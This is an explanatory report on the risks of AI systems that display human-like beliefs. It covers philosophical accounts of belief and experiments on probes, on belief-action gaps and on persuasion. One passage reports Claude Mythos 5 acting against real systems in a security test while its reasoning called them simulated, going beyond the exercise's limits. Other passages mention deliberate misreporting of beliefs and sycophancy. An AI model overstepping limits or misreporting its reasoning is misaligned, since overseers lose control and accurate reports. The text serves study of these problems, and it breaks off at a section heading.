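# Risks of AI that shows human-like beliefs: manipulation, entrenched bias and misrepresentation of what people believe

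## What it means for an AI system to have or show beliefs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often give answers that read like statements of belief. An assistant will say that one policy is wiser than another, that a user sounds worried, or that most people favour a ban. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine believes anything, but people act on these answers. The answers may manipulate readers, spread biases from the system's training text, or misreport what other people think.

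Suppose a father asks an assistant whether his twelve-year-old daughter should have a smartphone. The assistant replies that it would be better to wait until she is fourteen. It adds that he seems to have decided this already and mainly fears that she will miss out, and that most parents now agree with waiting. The reply makes three claims, though he may well take it as a single piece of advice. Any of them could be false while the others were true, and checking them would take research on children and phones, a conversation with the father, and a survey of parents.

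The opinion about phones is a *displayed belief*, an opinion or conviction that an AI expresses as its own. One risk of displayed beliefs is manipulation, which means changing someone's mind by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of letting them weigh the reasons. Another is entrenched bias, because an AI can repeat a slant in its training text as a considered view in thousands of separate conversations.

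The remark about what the father has decided comes from a *model of an individual*. If the guess is right, it makes him easier to flatter or pressure effectively. If it is wrong, he gets advice meant for somebody else, perhaps based on a stereotype about his sex or spelling. The sentence about most parents comes from a *model of a population* and risks misrepresenting what parents believe. The majority may not exist, or the answer may obscure disagreement among parents. In practice these risks compound, because an invented majority makes the opinion more persuasive and a guess about the father can determine which opinion he gets.

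### How an assistant produces an answer

The assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Given "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training, both of which adjust the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across the training data, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant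 by training it further on example conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that helpful, honest and harmless answers become more likely.

"It only predicts the next word" is a weak argument against the idea that an AI system has beliefs. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training, and a system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does.

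A model responds to a prompt, which includes the user's message, the conversation so far and usually some instructions from the company that offers the service. The prompt and post-training together produce a persona, a fairly stable character with a name, a tone and opinions. With new instructions, the same weights can produce a different persona with different opinions. So anyone who attributes beliefs to an AI system has to decide what they mean by "the system". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation thread and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

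### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. This covers creeds as well as ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what a creature or machine needs in order to believe something.

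Most philosophers of mind accept some version of the view that a belief is a stored representation. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O". To count as believing this, the robot must also retrieve the sentence when somebody asks what water consists of, and use it in inferences and plans. On this account, we find out whether a machine believes something by examining its internal workings.

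Researchers look for beliefs inside a model mostly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. The best-known case concerns the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes could recover the state of all sixty-four squares from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In later work, researchers altered the internal activity to flip one square in the model's representation of the board, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This second result matters more because it shows that the model used the information.

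Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. It should track the truth, cohere with other such states, be decodable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model produces. The methods available at the time fell short of these conditions. Millière and Buckner describe a companion study in which probes trained to detect true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Researchers are still looking for belief-like states inside models, for instance in Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, but Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that such methods are too fragile unless researchers anchor them in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language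 models represent the world, but leave open whether those representations amount to beliefs, since a belief must also connect with action.

A rival account, dispositionalism, holds that believing something consists in being ready to act and react accordingly. In one example, an alien called Rudolfo arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that American tax returns are normally due on 15 April. The standard objection is that people's behaviour may not match their beliefs. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had every reason to hide it. Many dispositionalists reply that the relevant dispositions include private thoughts and feelings. This accounts for the Muscovite's belief, but it makes whether a machine has beliefs depend on whether it has any inner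 life.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds a view of this kind and offers a way around the difficulty. He compares beliefs to personality traits: an extravert is someone who acts and reacts as extraverts do, whatever the wiring underneath. For machines he coins *belief\**, with an asterisk, which keeps the outward pattern and drops any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes\* a proposition P if it meets five conditions:

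- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when a user asks directly;
- it often does so when P bears on another question;
- it rarely outputs the opposite of P or a profession of ignorance;
- it commonly draws the obvious consequences of P when they matter to its answer;
- all this stays fairly stable until new evidence against P comes along.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the boundaries of believing\* vague. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron at the start of its response and cobalt at the end. Models of that time did much better on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Those models are now old, but checking whether answers are consistent still works as a test. If the assistant advises the father to wait until fourteen but gives the opposite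 advice when his daughter asks, it has displayed a belief without believing\* it.

On the remaining account, belief is a pattern that makes behaviour predictable. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, said we can predict what a thing will do from physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third approach the intentional stance. If someone boards up her windows and stocks up on food, the simplest explanation is that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and using physics or design would be unwieldy. He accepted that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs in this sense.

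This account makes it easy to attribute beliefs to current AI. Coding agents, programs built on language models, break a task into steps, edit files, run tests and change course when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. But they also note that users set the goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the behaviour may be a mix of separate tendencies from training and prompts. Their most serious worry is that a small change of wording can produce a very different answer. One reply is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs, which fits Chalmers's view. Another is that a single steady aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the shifting answers, which would make them evidence of lying rather than of a lack of belief.

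DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the pattern account ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might attribute beliefs to a thermometer. Adding background conditions would exclude the thermometer, but *AI Wellbeing* still concludes that every viable theory of this kind predicts that agents built on language models have beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that the outputs have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that the models cannot plausibly have.

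In a summary of *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2023) holds that how well the word "belief" fits an AI system depends on the system's contact with the world. A bare language model "knows" things only as an encyclopedia does. A chatbot has some contact with the world through its users, and vision, web access or a robot body would each make the word fit better. By that measure, the case for saying that AI systems have beliefs has grown stronger since 2023, because agents now browse the web, run code and observe the results.

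Several writers have looked for a term that lets research proceed without deciding whether AI systems really have beliefs. Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to have quasi-beliefs too, and that philosophers will eventually have to settle whether such systems have real ones. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a mock dialogue, a heckled speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions" and then with "belief-like representation", and the audience objects to that too. *Belief-like state* is a serviceable compromise. It means something in a system that works as a belief does, guiding many of its answers and choices, whether or not it is a belief in the full sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests experimentally whether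 such states predict what a model goes on to do.

### Systems that keep their beliefs on file

Some AI systems have explicit beliefs, which their designers built in as numbers that people can read and trace to their source. A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows, with probabilities attached. *The Synergies Between Understanding Belief Formation and Artificial Intelligence* (Lumbreras, 2022) gives the example of diseases and their symptoms. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and 90 per cent of those with it and 10 per cent of those without it have a fever. A patient's fever then raises the network's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the patient has the disease from 0.01 to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08.

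Doxastic logic, the logic of belief, does something similar for statements. The formula B_a p means "a believes p". In the approach that Jaakko Hintikka founded, it holds when p is true in every possible world compatible with what a believes. Formulas can be nested, so they can express the differences in the smartphone example exactly. Let p be "twelve-year-olds should wait for a phone", a the assistant and f the father. The assistant's own opinion is B_a p. Its guess about the father is B_a B_f p, "a believes that f believes p". Its claim about parents is a belief about how many people x satisfy B_x p. In this logic, none of these three implies another.

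*Can AI Help Us to Understand Belief?* (Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Oviedo, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers gave such formulas to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. The four provers it mentions solved some problems about belief and failed on others. A deeper limit is that the letter p can stand for any statement, so "John is sick" has the same formula whether a stranger or John's wife believes it.

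A language model has no file that lists its beliefs, so an observer has to infer them, usually from its output. Even its degree of confidence in a claim is hard to measure. Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Keeling and Street that all three usual methods are unreliable. Asking the model how confident it is produces a number that is subject to the randomness of text generation. Repeating the question and counting the answers gives results that depend on settings the user controls. Reading the model's probabilities shows how likely a word is, such as "Yes" at the start of a reply, but that depends on phrasing as well as on what the model takes to be true.

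### The "believing machine"

Vestrucci and colleagues also imagined a "believing machine", an AI system that would generate beliefs from large amounts of data. It would use pattern recognition to collect inputs and filter out irrelevant ones, then calculate probabilities and predict the outcomes of possible actions to support decisions. It would revise its beliefs using feedback from acting on them, fitting new evidence to old convictions.

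The idea grew out of research on *credition*, the study of believing as a process. Hans-Ferdinand Angel and Rüdiger Seitz, who developed the concept, describe four functions: fitting new perceptions and ideas into the existing network of beliefs, turning belief into action, keeping beliefs steady while circumstances change, and regulating how thought and emotion interact. Lumbreras finds a rough parallel in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward and punishment. The program acts, compares the outcome with its prediction, and uses the error to update its picture of the world.

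Vestrucci and colleagues base their main objection on emotion, where the parallel with human belief fails. They argue that the believing machine would be indifferent to what it believed and would have nothing at stake, whereas a person who comes to believe in gender equality lives differently afterwards. They add that the machine would need people to label its data and interpret ambiguous feedback.

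The objection conflates two senses of commitment. If commitment means a felt stake, then whether a system has it depends on whether the system is conscious, which no test of behaviour will settle. If it means that a belief strongly influences what a system does and resists revision, it can be measured. Lumbreras herself suggests a way to do this. She distinguishes the certainty of a belief from its "mightiness", the intensity with which someone holds it, and points out that statisticians already calculate how much each variable in a model affects the final decision. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) looks for commitments in this second, functional sense, ones that withstand attempts to debunk them.

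In any case, the assistant's indifference doesn't reassure the father. A friend who urged him to wait would be risking her reputation, and she might have children of her own. The assistant can give the same advice in the same tone with nothing at stake, and a different prompt can make it argue the opposite just as warmly.

### Why a convincing display is enough

Most of the harm does not depend on whether AI systems really have beliefs. If the father puts off buying the phone because a confident paragraph impressed him, the effect would be the same if the system that wrote it had no beliefs. A false report about most parents misleads him in the same way. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better these systems mimic human language, the more readily people see them as human-like. As the models improve, they therefore appear more like they have beliefs,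 whether or not they are any closer to having them.

Modeling an individual requires slightly more. Something in the system or in the text of the conversation has to carry information about the father and change the answers he gets. This doesn't require consciousness or belief in the full sense.

Lying is the clearest exception, because saying that an assistant lied, rather than that it was wrong, implies that it has some belief-like state that its statement contradicts. Saying that it schemed implies that it has intentions as well. But people can use an assistant to deceive others even if it has neither. A company that instructs its assistant to mislead customers has its own beliefs and intentions, and the assistant only has to sound sincere.

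## How well a model's stated beliefs match what it does

When the assistant tells the father that it would be better to wait until fourteen for a phone, it also gives him the impression that it holds this view. That impression can be false even if the advice is good. The assistant might not act on the view. For example, it might put a smartphone at the top of the list when he asks for birthday ideas an hour later. It might drop the view as soon as he objects. Or the view might belong only to the persona that the company's instructions set up. Researchers have looked for all three faults, and their results depend a good deal on the kind of question and the strength of the model.

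### One credence behind many answers

If a model believes something, its answers to different questions about the same matter should be consistent. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder based a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case had an underlying yes-or-no fact.

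The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were estimates of how likely the fact was, given as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were decisions. One prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. Anyone who wants the best average result would make the same decision in both, because the bet gains points on average once the chance of disease passes 20 per cent.

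Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, the model's credence that the fact holds, lies behind all 16 outputs. For each yes-or-no decision j they used the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model decides "yes", and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The number β_j sets how strongly the decision depends on the credence. Together, α_j and β_j determine the tipping point, the credence at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

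For the instruction to screen at 20 per cent, a model with β = 2 and α = 2.77 has its tipping point at 0.20. If its credence for a patient is 0.10, the right-hand side is 2.77 − 4.39 = −1.62, and the model recommends screening about 17 per cent of the time. At a credence of 0.40, it does so about 88 per cent of the time. A weaker model with the same tipping point but β = 0.5 recommends screening 40 per cent of the time for the first patient and 62 per cent for the second, so its credence has little effect on what it does.

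The researchers fitted these numbers on some of the cases. On new cases they inferred z from one group of answers, such as the three estimates, and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of outputs correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Weak models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general capability. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate on wordings and subject areas not used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, which supports the idea that the answers depended on a single credence.

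For the best models, the answer to a single direct request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Asking such a model how likely something is therefore gives a user a fair guide to how it will decide. Weaker models are harder to interpret. The probability they needed before acting changed with the wording, and it was often higher when the decision was framed as a bet. A weaker model that answers 30 per cent may be expressing something like a belief, but on its own scale.

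This evidence covers only yes-or-no questions of fact that the model settles in a single decision. It doesn't cover questions such as whether a twelve-year-old should have a phone, or estimates and decisions made after a long argument with a user. A model could also be consistently wrong and still pass, because these tests measure coherence rather than accuracy.

### Saying what the model does not act on

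A stricter test is whether a model's decisions use information that its statements leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to choose. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent probability of having the condition but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients have the condition more often than the others given 30 per cent, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

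This happened in all 16 combinations of four model set-ups and four medical tasks. To measure the effect, Yamin and colleagues predicted the patients' true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision cut the error by 15 per cent on average for Llama-4 Scout, the weakest performer, and by 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Decisions clearly moved the wrong way as the stated risk rose in only one of the 16 combinations. The stated probabilities therefore reflected the models' beliefs, but incompletely. The researchers add that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass their tests.

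A model can also have information and fail to use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small text maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 moves, they used probes to read the model's position from its internal activity, estimated from its choices which positions it preferred, and calculated how much value each move lost given both. This loss, the belief-action gap, averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and chose that direction anyway. The averages call for some caution because the estimated preferences predicted only 29 per cent of moves in unseen positions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing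 among four directions.

Reasoning narrowed the gap, but the written reasoning was a poor record of when the model decided. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the model also stated a choice in words, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled. Much of what a user takes for live deliberation may therefore have been written after the model decided.

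During security testing at Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake gave it access, and it acted against real systems while still calling them simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic at first thought the model believed this. For a fuller assessment in September 2026, its researchers reran the model from points in the record with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the network was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went beyond the limits of the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. The model abandoned its original plan only when it was told unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

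The model could read the evidence. When separate copies of the model were shown the same material one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of the model's own work followed. The company now regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers learned more from changing the evidence and watching the model's actions than from the model's own account.

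How well a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in general terms with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, weak preferences dropped out and the remaining ones matched the models' choices much better. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many answered "depends" or "equal preference" so consistently that the match fell to around zero or below. Someone who insists on a yes or no answer may therefore be creating part of the conviction that the model appears to have.

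### Dropping a view under pressure

It is reasonable to change one's mind when new evidence arrives, and Schwitzgebel's conditions for believing\* allow for it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla tested whether models also give way to mere insistence. They used five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. Once a model had rejected one of these, they pressed it without offering any evidence on the point. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing.

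All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, held out longer. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but the researchers still got every model to give in, mostly through philosophical scepticism. A model would concede that its confidence came only from its training data, then that this applied to the claim under discussion, and then withdraw the claim.

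The result is less damning than it sounds. A model counted as giving in if it did so in any one of five runs, and the study reports no rates. Suspending judgement counted the same as endorsing the falsehood, yet a philosophy student might suspend judgement about arithmetic in a seminar and still count her change afterwards. The study did not test people with the same script. It excluded answers openly framed as hypothetical, but could not exclude unmarked pretence. It also recorded only the models' statements, so it does not show whether a model that had just called the Earth flat would have planned a flight as if it were.

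Models' internal activity offers a little evidence on this question. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave open models prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" They measured how easily they could decode the true and false answers from the model's internal activity as it reasoned. The score ran from +1, where only the true answer was decodable, to −1, where only the false one was. For Gemma-3 27B, the median was 0.45 with no false claim in the prompt and −0.35 with one. It was −0.40 when the prompt cited Encyclopaedia Britannica for the claim and −0.22 when it cited an anonymous Reddit post. Llama-3 70B's median fell from 0.61 to 0.21 but stayed positive.

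These internal states also drove the answers. Amplifying one of the rivals steered the final answer in 67 to 85 per cent of attempts. The models could often predict the strength of their own competing states better than chance, so their self-reports carry some information. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever representation guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative moved Gemma's score furthest, to −0.49. The measure therefore shows that a claim in the prompt changes the model's internal computation, but it can't distinguish a model that has accepted the claim from one that is only acting as if it had.

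A model's views also drift without hostile pressure. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' answers, let text build up in the conversation, and asked again. In some runs, the model debated another model or faced ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, on moral dilemmas and on whether to help with risky requests. In others, it read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, or researched political subjects online, then answered survey questions. The researchers measured behaviour separately, through choices that implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of answers and of choices that changed for four of the models.

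| Model | Debate: answers / choices | Persuasion with facts: answers / choices | Reading: answers / choices | Online research: answers / choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

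Under persuasion, GPT-5's stated views changed more than its behaviour, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. In longer persuasion runs with these two models, stated views shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing. A user who sees an assistant's stated opinion hold steady after the early part of a long session could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

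Some of this movement may be reasonable. A moral dilemma has arguments on both sides, and a model that never changed its position would be little help in thinking one through. The paired models already disagreed on the safety questions, so the high rates do not carry over to everyday topics. The reading results are harder to defend as learning. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to the survey questions, the shifts did not consistently shrink, and giving the models only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the shifts. The general slant of a long text seems to have mattered more than any facts in it about the question. The researchers measured the shifts right after the reading, so how long they last is unknown.

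### Views that come with a persona

A model can act on a view and keep it under pressure, yet still mislead people about where the view comes from. Developers often train assistants not to claim consciousness because such claims can feed a user's delusions or misplaced trust. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied what else this training changes. They altered the internal activity of three small open models, one from the Llama family and two from Gemma. In one condition, they removed the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests, to imitate a model without safety training. In the other, they added a pattern associated with claiming to be conscious.

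| Question | Unaltered models | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the model itself have a mind? (0 to 10) | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| How far do animals have minds? (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| How far does technology have a mind? (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Does God exist? (−1 to +1) | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
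| Is there life after death? (−1 to +1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |

The models' answer about the afterlife went from a fairly firm no to a fairly firm yes, though nobody had given them an argument about it. Removing the refusal pattern and adding the consciousness pattern each brought the models' answers closer to those of the American public across 95 survey items on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, and adding the consciousness pattern had the larger effect. Removing the refusal pattern did not significantly change scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts.

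The word "restores" in the title is too strong, because on technology the unaltered models already matched people almost exactly, and the added pattern moved them far past the human average. The mind that the models attributed to human beings hardly changed, from 7.00 to 7.11, which counts against the explanation that the pattern simply makes a model say yes more often, without ruling it out. Removing a refusal pattern also only approximates skipping safety training. A more direct comparison, of Llama before and after its post-training, found that the internal pattern for attributing minds had turned further away from the one for safe behaviour. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the models' view of their own consciousness causes the other shifts, and larger models may behave differently.

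Even so, the study makes it hard to treat a displayed belief as a separate conclusion that the model reached on its merits. Opinions on distant subjects seem to come with the persona that post-training produces. A developer who means only to stop a chatbot from claiming feelings may unknowingly change what it tells people about God too. The same must be possible for the political and moral leanings that models pick up from training.

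Some of what sounds like settled conviction is specific to a single run rather than a stable feature of the model or the persona. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. If the father had asked the same question in a new conversation, the assistant might have weighed the matter differently and sounded equally sure.

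A persona's opinion isn't necessarily a lie. If an assistant tells a user that "it would be better to wait", it may give the same answer tomorrow, as long as the company doesn't change its instructions. The opinion misleads the user if he thinks the model formed it by weighing the research and would give it whatever persona it was assigned. He can't check this, because he usually sees neither the instructions nor the answers the same model gives without them.

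## How an AI's apparent conviction changes the weight people give its words

The father can't see the assistant's instructions, so he has to judge its advice partly by how it sounds. "It would be better to wait" sounds surer than "it might be better to wait", and a reply with two statistics seems better informed than one with none. These features don't necessarily reflect how reliable the assistant is on the subject. Several recent experiments measure how much such features influence people, and a simple model of how a person updates a belief makes the results easier to compare.

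### Belief updating as a weighted average

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, treat what an AI system writes as *testimony*, a statement that a listener takes as information about the world because someone, or something, said it. *Precision* is their term for the weight a person gives to that testimony, or to an existing belief, when updating. They explain the idea in words. Its simplest mathematical form is a weighted average:

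new belief = (prior precision × prior + testimony precision × statement) / total precision

The prior is what the person believed beforehand, and total precision is the sum of the two precisions. Suppose the assistant guessed wrong and the father was leaning towards buying the phone. On a scale from 0 to 100, his agreement with waiting is 30, with a precision of 4. The assistant's reply is equivalent to 80 on the same scale. If he gives the reply a precision of 1, his new belief is (4 × 30 + 1 × 80) / 5, or 40. At a precision of 2 it is about 47, and at 4 it is 55. The same claim can therefore leave him against waiting or slightly in favour, depending on how much weight he gives it.

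He also becomes more certain, because the precisions add up to 5, 6 or 8 instead of his original 4, so the next person who disagrees with him will find him harder to persuade. Repetition has a similar effect. If the assistant makes its claim four times and he counts each one as fresh evidence with a precision of 1, he reaches 55, just as if he had given a single reply a precision of 4. Counting each claim separately would be reasonable if four researchers had studied the question independently, but it is a mistake when one system repeats itself.

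A weighted average is the right way to combine two noisy measurements when the weights match their accuracy, so giving testimony a high precision isn't an error in itself. Someone who gave experts no weight would learn very little. It becomes an error when the weight depends on features unrelated to accuracy.

In the formula, a person always moves towards the statement, but real people sometimes move away from it. The formula also takes the weights as given, though people often judge a source by whether it agrees with them.

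### The interaction dials

Morrin and colleagues, who work in psychiatry and psychology, use the term "interaction dials" for the adjustable features of an AI system that shape the testimony a user receives. Some are technical settings for choosing the next word, and others are decisions about training or product design. The table lists six dials and their proposed effects.

| Dial | Setting | Proposed effect on the user's beliefs |
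|---|---|---|
| Memory | The assistant can draw on more of the current and earlier conversations | It seems more reliable and more like a person; old themes return and can harden into a private story |
| Persona | Warm and agreeable | Replies carry more weight and attachment grows; a persona that questions the user and admits uncertainty would slow the growth of conviction |
| Personalisation | Wording and arguments fit the user's outlook | The user feels understood, gives replies more weight and meets fewer rival views |
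| Voice | Warm and natural | The speaker seems more present and its words carry more weight; an artificial voice has less effect |
| Pacing | Fast replies | Sessions grow longer and the user takes in more testimony; slower replies leave time to check elsewhere |
| Output variability | Predictable wording | The assistant seems dependable and existing beliefs firm up; more variety can bring in new ideas, some of which feel like revelations, but too much makes replies incoherent |

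These design features would affect different parts of the formula. A warm voice would raise the precision the user assigns to each statement, while fast replies would mainly increase the number of statements. Memory could do both, because the assistant can return to last week's theme and seem more trustworthy for remembering it. Personalisation can change the statement itself by selecting arguments that suit the user.

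Most of the table is hypothesis, and Morrin and colleagues present it that way. They expect features that people experience socially, such as persona, to matter more than the technical settings, but they call this an open question. They cite experiments for only part of the list. In one, longer answers made users more confident even though they were no more accurate. In another, users best judged how much to trust the AI, and performed best on a task, when it expressed moderate uncertainty. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agreed with users even when this made it less accurate, made political attitudes more extreme and more certain.

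The argument about voice, pacing and output variability relies on a comparison with drugs that change how significant things seem or how easily people revise their beliefs. Morrin and colleagues compare only the direction in which beliefs move, and don't claim that a chatbot setting has the same effect on the brain as a drug. They suggest that researchers could test these settings in use by recording each major change and then looking for shifts in users' language and beliefs, as others have done with changes to social media feeds.

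The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Morrin and colleagues cite experiments in which even a little personal information made an AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compares generic messages, messages tailored to the reader and live conversations. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the tailored messages and the conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. Differences between the formats were also generally not significant among people who started with similar views.

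### Confidence and detail

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence and detail together. The researchers asked 304 American adults to judge 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100 that skipped the midpoint. After each judgment, participants read a reply they knew came from an AI and moved the slider again. Detailed replies contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. To vary the confidence, the researchers had a language model rewrite a neutral reply with either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or words such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the underlying content the same.

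Wu and colleagues found that people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged reply, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Extra detail added about 3.7 points. Detail also made people more likely to switch sides, as did a neutral tone compared with a hedged one. An emphatic tone did not, although people felt that emphatic replies had influenced them about as much as neutral ones. Each tone was compared with the hedged version, so the advantage of neutral over emphatic replies is less certain than the advantage of both over hedged ones.

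The neutral tone was both the most effective and the default. The model left out words such as "might" and "possibly" unless the researchers asked for them. A company therefore doesn't have to make its assistant sound dogmatic to give it influence, because plain statements without hedges work at least as well. The five-point difference between the hedged and neutral replies came from tone, which in this experiment carried no information about whether the claim was true.

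The weighted average fits some of these results. People with weaker initial views moved further, and tone affected them more. But in 19 per cent of trials, people moved away from the AI's position, which the formula doesn't allow. Some had misread which side the AI was on, but the figure was still 12 per cent when Wu and colleagues used the position participants thought the AI held. People moved away more often after hedged replies, perhaps because the hedging made them distrust the source.

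In the experiment, participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63 to 80 per cent. On matters of opinion, where the AI took a side at random, agreement with it rose from 50 to 65 per cent. The experiment can't show whether a confident tone makes people just as ready to accept a falsehood, because the AI was always right about the factual claims.

### An AI that agrees and an AI that gives in

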